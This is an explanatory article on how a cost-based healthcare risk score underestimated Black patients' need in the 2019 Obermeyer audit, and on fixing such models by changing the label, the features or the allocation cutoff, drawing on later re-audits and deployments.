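# Correcting a healthcare risk model that underestimates a group's need: change the label, the features or the allocation rule

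## How a risk score decides who gets extra care, and how one score missed sicker Black patients

A healthcare risk model is a statistical model that uses what an insurer or hospital already knows about a patient to predict an outcome such as a hospital stay or the size of next year's medical bills. Health systems in the United States use these predictions to decide who gets help that they cannot afford to give everyone. This is often a place on a care management programme, which offers patients with complex illnesses extra nurses, extra appointments and someone to coordinate their care. Some risk models underestimate one group's need, so members of that group have to be sicker than other people to get the same help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues documented the most famous case, which concerns Black patients, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). Developers and health systems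 can correct this kind of fault by changing the outcome the model predicts, the information it uses, or the rule that turns its predictions into places on the programme.

### From insurance claims to a place on the programme

Care management is expensive. It relies on teams of dedicated nurses, social workers and community health workers (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2025, *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*), and the health system also has to hold open primary care appointments for the people it enrols. Places are therefore limited, so somebody has to choose who gets them.

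Ideally, health systems would choose the patients whom the programme would help most. That is hard to know, because it means estimating how each patient's coming year would go with the programme and without it, and nobody ever observes both. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest need for care will benefit most. Need is also hard to determine, so most developers use cost in its place. A patient who is about to need a lot of care will presumably cost a lot, and insurers keep excellent records of cost. This replaces the question of whom the programme would help with the question of who will be expensive next year, which ordinary statistics can handle.

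The mechanics are fairly simple. Hileman, Mehmud and Rosenberg (2016), in *Risk Scoring in Health Insurance*, a primer for the Society of Actuaries, set out the standard recipe. To predict next year's costs, the developer starts with past patients whose records cover two consecutive years. The earlier year supplies the *features*, the pieces of information that the model uses to make its prediction: age, sex, groups of diagnoses, prescriptions. The later year supplies the *label*, the outcome that the developer trains the model to predict, which here is each patient's medical spending. Actuaries usually divide that spending by the average, so that a score of 1.0 means average cost and a score of 0.1 means a tenth of it. A regression then finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the features as close as possible to the real figures:

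score = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Each x is one feature (for example, 1 if the patient had a diagnosis of cardiovascular disease and 0 if not), and each β is the amount that feature adds to the score. The developer then applies the weights to current patients' latest year of claims to get a prediction for the next year. Commercial products differ, but their weights are always fitted only to the label. If some kind of patient has tended to cost less in the past, for whatever reason, the model will predict lower costs for such patients to the extent that the features distinguish them from others.

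Cost was the usual label across the industry. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016) compared 23 models that predict next year's spending and 19 that explain spending in the current year. It judged all of them on how well they matched spending, including how well they identified the top 1% of spenders. The models used claims data on diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions and sometimes the previous year's costs, but no clinical measurements of how severe an illness was. Obermeyer and colleagues report that this Society of Actuaries comparison included the algorithm they later audited, and that the industry estimates such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

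Cost in these models is a *proxy label*, which developers use in place of the outcome they care about, illness or need. The *allocation rule* turns scores into decisions. It is usually a *cutoff*, a score above which a patient is eligible for the programme. The health system in the 2019 audit had two cutoffs. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it alerted the primary care doctor, supplied some background from the patient's records and asked the doctor to consider whether the programme would help.

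### Calibration within groups

An auditor who wants to know whether such a score is biased has several tests to choose from. One could ask whether the programme takes Black and White patients at equal rates, or whether patients with the same outcome get the same average score whatever their race. In general no score can pass every such test at once, so the auditor has to pick. Obermeyer and colleagues picked *calibration within groups*, because it lies closest to how health systems use the score. A score is calibrated within groups when patients with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to:

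E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

R is the risk score, Y is the outcome, and W and B stand for White and Black patients. E is the expected value, or average, among the patients who meet the conditions after the bar. White and Black patients with the same score should have the same average outcome.

This test suits a programme with a cutoff, because patients with the same score get the same decision. Suppose that at some score White patients have four chronic illnesses on average and Black patients have five. With a cutoff at that score, Black patients have to be sicker on average to qualify, even though the cutoff is the same for everyone and the model doesn't use race as an input.

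Someone has to choose which outcome Y stands for, and the same score can pass a test with one choice and fail it with another.

### What the 2019 audit found

Researchers who study commercial algorithms usually have to guess at what is in them, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's scores, its inputs, the outcome the manufacturer had trained it to predict, and the patients' later health records. They studied all primary care patients at a large academic hospital who were in risk-based contracts (contracts that make a health system partly responsible for what its patients cost) from 2013 to 2015. The sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race or ethnicity. Many patients appeared in more than one year, so the data covered 11,929 patient-years for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients. Commercial insurance covered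 71.2% of the patients, and Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people over 65, covered the rest.

The algorithm's features came from a year of insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs. The manufacturer specifically excluded race. The label was total medical spending in the following year.

The researchers measured health by counting each patient's *active chronic conditions*, the long-term illnesses recorded as active in a given year. The raw averages show much of the racial disparity even before patients with equal scores are compared.

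| Average per patient-year | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Medical spending | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Days in hospital | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |

Black patients had 58% more active conditions than White patients and were nearly three years younger on average, but their care cost only 12% more. Their average score was two percentiles higher, roughly what one would expect from a score that tracks cost.

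Black patients were consistently sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The gap matters most at the 97th percentile, where patients are automatically identified for the programme. There, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

A count of conditions is a crude measure because it depends on a doctor having made each diagnosis, and two patients with the same diagnosis can differ greatly in how sick they are. So the researchers also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) was 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients'. Their HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. From earlier trials and long-running cohort studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that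 the blood pressure difference implies a 7.6% difference in the risk of death, and the blood sugar difference implies a 30% difference. Black patients also had worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol at equal scores. These results make it hard to attribute the gap merely to how doctors code diagnoses.

The researchers ran several checks and ruled out a large distortion from the programme itself. If the programme had made its members healthier, patients with high scores would have looked healthier than their scores implied, and the health data would not have been a reliable check on the prediction. Any such effect on the comparison would have been small anyway, because enrolled patients made up only 1.3% of the observations.

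The health gap affected who got help. In a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors could have corrected some of this, since they largely made the final decision on enrolment, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the health system had filled the same number of places at random among patients with similar scores. That difference is well within chance. Enrolment also didn't follow the score very closely. The patients who enrolled accounted for 2.9% of all spending, whereas an equally large group with the highest predicted costs would have accounted for 10.0%. Doctors' judgement and administrative rules (which clinic a patient attended, whether the patient lived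 in a nursing home) evidently changed who enrolled a good deal, but did little for the sicker Black patients whom the score had ranked too low.

These results came from a single hospital's patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. That is a total over the whole dataset, so it can't be compared directly with the hospital's 4.8 and 3.8, but it also shows Black patients were sicker at the same score, and the manufacturer had little to gain from finding this. The researchers did not name the product. For *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Scientific American asked eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the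 Society of Actuaries about the findings, and all of them declined to comment.

### Fair on cost, unfair on illness

When Y is spending instead of illness, the gap between Black and White patients is small. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost 3% more than White patients ($5,147 versus $4,995). In the top 5% of scores, they cost 4% more ($35,541 versus $34,059). An auditor who checked the score against spending, the outcome it was built to predict, would have found very little wrong.

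Both results can hold because, among equally sick patients, Black patients cost less. With the number of chronic conditions held equal, their spending was $1,801 a year lower on average. A little algebra shows what follows. Call the shortfall d, let H be the number of conditions, and let b be the spending that each extra condition adds. Real costs do not rise in a straight line, but suppose for simplicity that they do. Average spending C is then:

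White patients: C = a + bH

Black patients: C = a + bH − d

Take Black and White patients with the same score, and suppose the score is perfectly calibrated on cost, so that average spending is equal in the two groups. Setting the two lines equal gives

H(Black) − H(White) = d / b

At any score, the Black patients have d/b more illnesses than the White patients. Predicting cost more accurately does not close this gap, because even a perfect prediction of cost would produce it. As long as d is above zero, no score can be calibrated on both cost and illness. Coots and colleagues treat the case as a standard example of *label bias*, a systematic mismatch between the proxy label and the true outcome that differs between groups.

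### Why equally sick patients cost different amounts

Part of the $1,801 reflects the mix of illnesses, since some conditions cost more to treat than others. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses, rather than just the same number of illnesses, the shortfall fell to $1,144. So the mix of illnesses accounts for roughly a third of the difference. The rest is a difference in spending on patients whose records showed the same illnesses.

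Black patients also had a different mix of spending, with less on inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and more on emergency visits and dialysis. This looks like what happens when people get care late, after a disease has done damage, though the spending figures alone cannot prove it.

The researchers draw on earlier work for two broad explanations, the first of which is poverty. Everybody in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance cannot be the reason. But an insured patient may still live far from a clinic, have no car, be unable to leave a job or a child for the afternoon, or not know that a symptom is worth a visit. To the extent that Black patients are poorer on average, these obstacles lower their spending more. Coots and colleagues also mention unequal enrolment in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. That may matter in other populations, but it can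 explain little in a sample of commercial and Medicare patients.

The other explanation is that race affects care directly. Doctors may discriminate against Black patients or misjudge them; psychologists have documented differences in how physicians perceive Black patients' intelligence and pain tolerance. Black patients also trust the health system less, which some researchers trace partly to the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for decades. Obermeyer and colleagues consider a trial in Oakland, California, the best evidence for a direct effect. Its organisers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor took up noticeably more of the preventive care offered. Poverty cannot explain that difference, because poor patients were equally likely to see either doctor.

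Nobody has divided the $1,801 among these causes. The split hardly matters for judging cost as a label, because any of the causes makes spending a worse gauge of need for Black patients than for White patients. It matters more for choosing a replacement label, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor also has fewer chances to get a diagnosis. Some of the same obstacles could therefore keep illnesses out of the record and make even the 4.8 conditions an undercount.

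Obermeyer and colleagues rightly treat cost as an understandable choice. Saving money is one of the programme's aims, sick people generally do cost more, and bills are among the most thoroughly recorded data in medicine. But care management does not reduce every kind of spending. It works mainly by preventing crises that end in an emergency room or a hospital bed, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Total cost is therefore an imprecise target even for a health system concerned only with its budget. When the researchers trained new models to predict avoidable costs or illness instead, the make-up of the highest-scoring group changed considerably.

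### A gap can arise in two ways

A score can also predict illness accurately on average and still be wrong for the people who matter most. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2019 case using synthetic data released by the original team, which are artificial patient records made to resemble the real ones. They converted each risk score into the number of chronic conditions it implied and compared this with the number the patient had. The averages were 1.35 and 1.36, so the score looked accurate on average.

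They then sorted the patients into five groups, each with features that pointed to similar levels of illness. The group with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions accounted for about a third of all patient-years, and the score understated its illness by 0.78 conditions per patient. The score overstated illness in the four healthier groups by between 0.19 and 0.72 conditions, so the errors cancelled in the overall average. A different grouping showed a larger gap among the 3% with the most earlier conditions and kidney disease, who had 7.7 conditions when the score implied 4.3.

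An error like that affects sick patients of every race, but it falls more heavily on Black patients because a larger share of them are very sick. The high blood pressure group included 49% of Black patient-years and 33% of White patient-years. Even among the broadly similar patients within that group, the score understated Black patients' illness by 0.61 conditions more than White patients' illness. Comparing the overall Black and White averages gives a gap of 0.65, which combines the two problems. The distinction affects the repair, because correcting every very sick patient's score by the same amount would help many Black patients but leave the gap within the group unchanged.

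These numbers describe the synthetic file, not the hospital's real patients, and no health system used the score to predict the number of illnesses. But the direction of the result matches the original audit, and the exercise shows that an accurate overall average gives little assurance that a score is accurate for each group.

### Three places to make a correction

What to change depends on whether the model predicts the wrong thing, predicts the right thing but badly for one group, or makes good predictions that the health system turns into bad decisions.

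If a model predicts the wrong thing, the obvious fix is to change the label. In the 2019 case, the manufacturer's model predicted spending well, but spending was a poor measure of need.

If the label is sound but the predictions are still worse for one group, the features are the more likely cause. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, give an example in which family history of disease was less completely reported for Black participants. Having no recorded family history was therefore weaker evidence of low risk for Black participants than for White ones. A model that did not use race could not account for this difference, and it underpredicted Black participants' risk. Developers can also change the features of a model whose label is biased. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias,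 and everything but the kitchen sink*, returned to the care management case to examine how the choice of features affects a model that uses spending as a proxy for need.

A health system can also keep the model and change the allocation rule, such as by moving the cutoff for one group or adding places. That makes most sense when the predictions are accurate but lead to bad decisions. The selection method was based on the assumption that the sickest patients were the ones extra nursing could help. If they were not, even a perfect forecast of illness would give places to the wrong people.

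An auditor can tell the faults apart by running the calibration formula twice. The first run uses the model's own label as Y. A clear gap between groups means that the model is failing at the task its developers set, and the features are worth checking. The second run uses the best available measure of the outcome that people care about. A score that passes the first run but fails the second, as the 2019 score did, has the wrong label. If the score passes both and the programme still reaches the wrong patients, the problem is the allocation rule. The second run is the weak point of this method, because an auditor who has only billing data cannot do it.

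## Predicting illness instead of cost

A developer who changes the label can leave nearly everything else alone. The past patients stay the same, and so do their features and the statistical method. Only the column of outcomes is new. In an ordinary regression, the developer looks for the weights that make the total squared error as small as possible:

Cost model: minimise Σ (Cᵢ − scoreᵢ)²

Illness model: minimise Σ (Hᵢ − scoreᵢ)²

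The cost model predicts Cᵢ, what patient i cost in the outcome year, and the illness model predicts Hᵢ, the number of active chronic conditions patient i had. Both scores are weighted sums of the same features, but with different weights. Suppose two people have diabetes and kidney disease, and one sees three specialists while the other rarely gets to a clinic. The cost model will tend to rank the regular visitor well ahead, because similar patients have cost more. The illness model is less likely to do so, but it still can, because people who rarely see a doctor also get fewer diagnoses. The health system then ranks its current patients by the illness score and fills the same number of places.

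### The same patients under three labels

Obermeyer and colleagues tried this on the hospital data from their audit. They trained three models in the same way, without race as an input, on a random two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the remaining third. The first predicted total cost, as the commercial algorithm did, but used training data from this hospital's patients instead of a national population. The second predicted avoidable cost, defined as the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year.

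For each model, they took the patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk and calculated the share of each outcome those patients later accounted for.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

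Each model did best on its own label, but not by much. The best and worst models differ by three to four percentage points on every outcome. The racial make-up of the group varies far more, with the Black share almost doubling between the top row and the bottom one. The researchers express this as a test of label choice:

P(Black | R > t) = P(Black | R′ > t)

R and R′ are scores from models trained on different labels, and t is a cutoff that admits a similar number of patients under each. If the choice of label didn't affect the racial makeup of the admitted group, the two sides would be equal, but they are 14.1% and 26.7%.

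The illness model selected a higher share of Black patients than the cost model, and its group was also sicker, with about 40% more of the hospital's active chronic conditions. The difference in sickness makes the result persuasive. The higher share alone wouldn't be enough to show which label is right, because a model could also raise it by ranking healthy Black patients above sick White ones.

Avoidable cost falls in the middle, probably because poor access to care affects it differently. A patient who can't get to a specialist has no specialist's bill but may well have an emergency bill later. Black patients in this sample had fewer outpatient visits than White patients and nearly twice as many emergency visits, so counting only emergency and hospital costs removes some of the distortion.

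Fitting the cost model more closely to local patients did not increase the share of Black patients in the top group, which was 17.7% under the commercial score and 14.1% under the hospital's own cost model. The samples differ slightly, so the drop may not mean much, but it does not support the idea that a better forecast of spending would solve the problem.

Relabelling reached only 26.7%, while the original audit's simulated swap of healthier White patients for sicker Black patients reached 46.5%, for two reasons. The swap used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance. It also exchanged patients in one direction only, so sick White patients below the cutoff stayed there, whereas a model that predicts illness has to rank everyone and moves those patients up too. The 46.5% therefore measures how much the cost score disadvantaged Black patients at the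 cutoff, and is a poor target for a working model.

### What doctors' judgement added

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with equally large groups chosen by four simulated rules, to see what doctors' choices added. Two of the rules kept the real enrolment rate within each percentile of the commercial score and changed only which patients were enrolled. The other two ignored the commercial score and took the patients with the highest predicted cost or the worst predicted health.

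| Who fills the places | Black share | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who really enrolled | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Random patients within each score percentile | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Patients with the worst predicted health within each score percentile | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
| Patients with the highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
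| Patients with the worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The patients who enrolled had no more chronic conditions on average than patients drawn at random from those with the same scores, so by this measure doctors who knew the patients chose no better than chance. The doctors may have had good reasons that the data don't capture, such as whether a patient wanted the help or had family to provide it. The simulations could not include those reasons or the programme's administrative rules.

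A health system that has bought a cost score and can't change it could compromise by choosing patients by predicted illness within each score percentile. Compared with the random draw, this nearly doubled the selected patients' share of chronic conditions and raised the proportion who were Black by more than eight percentage points, while their share of costs stayed the same. But sick patients with low cost scores still had little chance of a place, because few people at those scores enrolled.

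Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health captured the most illness. It also captured more than twice as much of the hospital's spending as the real programme did. A strict ranking by predicted cost would be better at finding expensive patients, but the health system wasn't using one.

### Is the lost accuracy a real loss?

Predicting illness instead of cost seems to make the model less effective at finding expensive patients. In the three-label experiment, patients picked by the illness model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, about a quarter less than the 16.5% for those picked by the cost model. Whether this matters depends on the reason for finding expensive patients.

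If spending was only a stand-in for need, the health system loses nothing it wanted when the new model predicts spending less accurately. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel take this view in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, describing the switch from spending to a more direct measure of need as a gain in both accuracy and equity. On that reading the cost model is the inaccurate one, since its top group contained 10.5% of the chronic conditions, when a model predicting illness from the same features could have produced a top group with 14.8% of them.

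Payers have a reasonable case for predicting cost. An insurer funds these programmes partly to reduce its bills, and a patient who will cost $60,000 offers more room for savings than one who will cost $6,000. Spending also reflects severity to some extent, whereas a simple count of illnesses gives arthritis the same weight as kidney failure.

But care management can't prevent every large bill. When it saves money, it does so by keeping people out of emergency rooms and hospital beds, so the avoidable-cost column is the better measure of what a payer could save. The total-cost model captured 18.7% of avoidable cost and the illness model 18.2%, a difference not much larger than the statistical error in each figure. The model trained on avoidable cost captured 21.5%. Even a payer interested only in savings would therefore do better to predict avoidable cost than total cost, and in this hospital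 that change would have raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

This argument is incomplete because "avoidable" here covers all emergency and hospital spending, much of which no programme could prevent. Only a trial can show how much money enrolling a given kind of patient saves. An insurer that also needs to forecast total spending for its budget can keep a cost model for that and use a different model to choose patients.

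Insurers and patients also have a conflict of interest that no choice of statistics removes. Illness that never leads to a bill costs the insurer nothing, but the patient still suffers from it. A cost label can therefore be exactly right for the organisation that pays for the model and wrong for the people it ranks.

### The manufacturer's repair

The manufacturer of the audited algorithm did not give up cost entirely. After it had confirmed the bias on its national data, Obermeyer and colleagues suggested that it keep its existing sample, features and training process and replace the label with an index that combined a prediction of health with a prediction of cost. The new label cut Black patients' excess of active chronic conditions from 48,772 to 7,758:

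(48,772 − 7,758) / 48,772 = 84%

This is the best-known result in the literature on correcting such models, and it is impressive in some ways. The test covered millions of patients and used the company's own systems, which is evidence that the method can work outside a university. It also needed no special statistical technique to make the predictions independent of race. The researchers argue that the hard part of relabelling is understanding the medicine well enough to define a better outcome and then extracting that outcome from the data.

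The 84% figure measures the gap in recorded chronic conditions, which is close to what the health part of the new label was meant to capture, so a large improvement is roughly what one would expect. Blood pressure or blood sugar readings, which the original audit used, would have been a more independent check. The figure also comes from rescoring existing records. It does not directly measure how many more Black patients would get a nurse, because that depends on the cutoff and on doctors who, at one hospital at least, did not follow the score closely.

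### Isolating the effect of the label

The manufacturer's result compares a commercial product with its replacement. Modenesi and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in their re-audit of the synthetic records. They fitted two penalised regressions with the same features and the same method. One predicted cost (on a logarithmic scale, which keeps a few enormous bills from dominating) and the other predicted the number of active chronic conditions. They converted both sets of predictions into an implied number of conditions and calculated the racial gap in each model's errors:

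gap = average of (predicted − actual) for Black patients − average of (predicted − actual) for White patients

A negative gap means that the model understates illness more for Black patients than for White patients. The gap was about −0.60 conditions for the cost model and −0.13 for the illness model, a difference of 0.47 (95% interval 0.35 to 0.58). The two models differ only in the label, so the label accounts for that difference. Changing the label from cost to illness removed more than three-quarters of the gap.

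Relabelling reduced both the commercial score's errors for very sick patients of every race and its racial gap between similar patients. In each of the five groups of similar patients, the illness model's average error was less than a quarter of a condition in either direction, so it no longer scored the sickest group far too low. No group showed a clear racial gap under the illness label, and among patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the Black–White gap was 0.36 conditions smaller than under the cost model.

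Finding no clear gap doesn't mean there is no gap. For 98% of Black patient-years, the data rule out a gap of more than half a condition within the patient's group, but half a condition isn't trivial when the average patient had only 1.35. The small overall gap of −0.13 is also just distinguishable from zero.

The re-audit also found a gap between men and women, which no one had been looking for in 2019. The cost model overstated women's illness relative to men's by 0.73 conditions, a larger gap than the one between Black and White patients, presumably because women in these records had higher bills for the same number of conditions. The gap was much smaller in the commercial score, at 0.11, and did not appear in the illness model. A developer who kept cost as the label and corrected only for race could have left sick men at a considerable disadvantage without noticing.

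### When several labels are defensible

A developer who rejects total cost must still choose what to predict instead, such as avoidable cost, the number of active chronic conditions, or the number of medical visits connected with those conditions. None of these measures health itself, and people who agree that the programme should go to the sickest patients could reasonably prefer different ones. A decision about data definitions might therefore determine whether a patient gets a place.

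Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens. They used the same synthetic records and the three labels from the 2019 experiments. Instead of comparing only the three separate models, they considered every weighted mixture of their predictions:

score = α₁ × predicted total cost + α₂ × predicted avoidable cost + α₃ × predicted chronic conditions

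The researchers put the predictions on a common scale so that those in dollars don't dominate, then combine them using weights α that are zero or more and add up to 1. A weight of 1 on one label reproduces the single-label model. For ordinary linear regression, combining the predictions gives the same scores as training one model on the combined labels, so the findings apply to both methods.

Next, for each patient, they used an optimisation program to find the best and the worst rank that any set of weights could produce. If a programme has κ places, a patient whose best rank is within the top κ and whose worst rank is outside it is one whose selection depends on the weights. The researchers call the share of such patients the *ambiguity*:

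A = (number of patients selected under some weights but not others) / (number of patients)

The result was nearly 5%. For comparison, they kept a single label and allowed any linear model that predicted it almost as well as the best one. That changed the decision for just over 1% when the label was chronic conditions and slightly more than 2% when it was total cost. These figures are not quite comparable with the 5% because, according to the paper's formulas, they are shares of the patients originally selected, while the 5% is a share of all patients. Since far fewer patients are selected than not, taking the formulas literally would make the effect of label choice look even larger.

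Five per cent of all patients is a large share relative to the number of places available. When Watson-Daniels and colleagues selected the riskiest 10%, a little more than half of the selected patients kept their places under every possible mixture. Those patients have a strong claim because enrolling them doesn't require settling which label to use. The remaining places depend on the weights, and a health system that turns away a patient who would qualify under different weights should be able to explain its choice of label.

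The researchers also searched for the mixture of labels that put the most Black patients in the top 3%. It gave a weight of 0.95 to chronic conditions, 0.05 to total cost and zero to avoidable cost, making it nearly identical to the illness model. Here the most equal label was also very nearly the most direct measure of illness, but that need not be true elsewhere. In a modified version of the data, they placed a protected group mainly in middle age and created one label that favoured the young and another that favoured the old. A mixture selected more of the group than either label did, but only because the search was designed to maximise the group's selection. A mixture found this way still requires a separate argument that it measures need.

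*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested a method that compares how readily a model can learn each group's outcomes under each candidate label. The researchers applied it to the same three labels with a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and concluded that a sample of that size was enough to identify the least biased label. The method can only choose among labels the developer has collected.

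### What vendors and health systems have changed

On the day the 2019 audit appeared, New York's Department of Financial Services and Department of Health wrote to the algorithm's developer about it, according to *Unabashed Bias* (2021), a law review article. Press reports identified the algorithm as a product of Optum, the business services arm of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

In *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Morse quotes Optum as welcoming the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost" while calling their conclusions misleading. Optum also said that the score was only one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The model did predict cost well, but that doesn't answer the criticism that cost was the wrong thing to predict. Doctors were supposed to use their own knowledge alongside the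 score, but the enrolment figures from the audited hospital suggest that they corrected very little of the problem in practice.

The company was more cooperative in private. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* (2021), Obermeyer described a revised algorithm, built with the company, that predicted several measures of health need instead of cost. He credited it with the 84% reduction and said his team had found similar results with other partners. He did not say that hospitals had started using it, so the interview is evidence that a better product existed, but not that patients were benefiting from it.

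The problem extended beyond one company. Phatakwala, writing for the healthcare company Evolent, called the findings a wake-up call and wrote that insurers and providers across the country relied heavily on past spending to rank their patients. As a vendor, Evolent has an interest in making this claim, but the claim fits what the Society of Actuaries' comparison had already shown about the market.

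Some programmes now use models that predict medical events. Each month, Maryland's primary care programme scores every traditional Medicare patient of a participating doctor on their risk of avoidable hospital events. *Predicting avoidable hospital events in Maryland* reports that the 10% of patients with the highest risk scores in April 2020 had 48.7% of those events in the following month. The score predicted these events considerably better than the federal risk scores that Medicare uses to adjust payments for expected cost. Goetschius, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating a Predictive Model of Avoidable Hospital Events*, checked the model for bias by race and sex and found none large enough to matter. Maryland was already issuing these scores within months of the 2019 audit, so they may not have been a response to it, but they show that a large public programme can use a label other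 than spending.

UC Davis Health, a Californian health system, uses a care management model that predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or an emergency visit in the next 12 months. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, tested it on 114,311 patients. The model overstated everyone's risk because its developers had trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without an event, although events are uncommon. But it underestimated the risk of Black and Hispanic patients relative to White patients. At the same predicted risk, Black and Hispanic patients' odds of an unplanned hospital stay were about 14% higher. The model also underestimated the risk of people in the least healthy neighbourhoods.

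The same model looks better for Black patients on a different test. At the programme's cutoff, it flagged 51% of the Black patients who later had an unplanned hospital stay, compared with 39% of the White patients. Black patients were about twice as likely to have such a stay (8.9% against 4.4%), which puts more of them above any cutoff. Both results are correct, but the earlier result is more relevant to whether patients with equal scores have equal need.

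UC Davis avoided the mistake of predicting spending, but its model still fell short on the outcome it was built to predict. This suggests a problem with the model's input data. In interviews, people who knew the local communities told the team that some patients rarely came to clinics or had trouble with transport, and that these patients' records were more likely to have gaps.

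## Labels when illness itself is under-recorded

A chronic condition is recorded only if the patient saw a clinician, the clinician recognised the illness or ordered the right test, and someone entered the diagnosis. If one group has less access to care, a developer who changes the label from cost to a count of chronic conditions may correct only part of the model's underestimate of that group's need.

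### How equal illness produces unequal labels

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, write the recorded label as a product:

ỹ = y × t

Here y is 1 if the patient has the illness and 0 if not, t is 1 if someone tested for it, and ỹ is what the record shows. An untested patient gets a 0, exactly like a healthy one. For a whole group g, this means:

P(ỹ = 1 | g) = P(y = 1 | g) × P(t = 1 | y = 1, g)

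The recorded rate of an illness is the true rate multiplied by the chance that a person who has it is diagnosed. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups have diabetes, and doctors diagnose 80% of the cases in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded rates will be 16% and 12%, and a model that fits them perfectly will predict less diabetes in the second group.

Small obstacles compound because detection takes several steps. If each of three steps (the appointment, the test and the entry in the record) has a 90% chance of happening, the label includes about 73% of patients' illness. At 80% per step, it includes about 51%.

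In the 2019 figures, Black patients at the automatic enrolment cutoff had an average of 4.8 recorded conditions, and White patients had 3.8. If the records captured 80% of Black patients' conditions and 90% of White patients', the true averages would be 6.0 and 4.2, and the gap would be 42% instead of 26%. A new model that removed the gap in recorded conditions would still leave Black patients with 12.5% more actual conditions than White patients at the same score.

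These detection rates are invented. Still, an auditor who checks the score against recorded conditions can't find this kind of error, because the records are missing the same illnesses as the label. The manufacturer's 84% improvement has the same weakness, and even blood test results exist only for patients who were tested.

### Do doctors test similar patients equally?

In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) compared Black and White adults in the emergency departments of two teaching hospitals, one in Boston and one in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They paired visits exactly on age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a rating of urgency on arrival). The pairing left 94,320 visits in Boston and 141,510 in Ann Arbor.

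| Test | White rate minus Black rate, Boston | White rate minus Black rate, Ann Arbor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 1.7 points | 2.0 points |
| Metabolic panel | 1.5 points | 1.9 points |
| Blood culture | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Troponin (heart damage) | −2.1 points | −2.2 points |

The gaps are small, and the troponin gap is in the opposite direction. The gap in blood counts in Boston was 9.1 points before matching, so most of it disappeared once the researchers compared similar visits. The data also don't show which group got the right amount of testing, since White patients may have had unnecessary tests. Emergency care is an imperfect guide to the routine appointments where doctors usually find diabetes or kidney disease, and the comparison leaves out people who never came in.

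Unequal testing doesn't always bias a model. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) defines *disparate censorship* as any difference in testing rates between groups, and *undertesting* as a difference in testing rates between patients with the same risk. If two groups have the same mix of features, and those features predict illness equally well in both, missed diagnoses lower both groups' scores equally because nothing in the model's inputs distinguishes the groups.

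When the mix of features differs between the groups, it matters which group doctors undertest. The researchers simulated this and measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The two groups' AUCs stayed within 0.01 of each other when doctors undertested the lower-risk group, but the gap grew when they undertested the higher-risk group, because most of the sick people were in that group and doctors missed more of them. Black patients were the sicker group in the 2019 audit, so undertesting them would be the harmful case.

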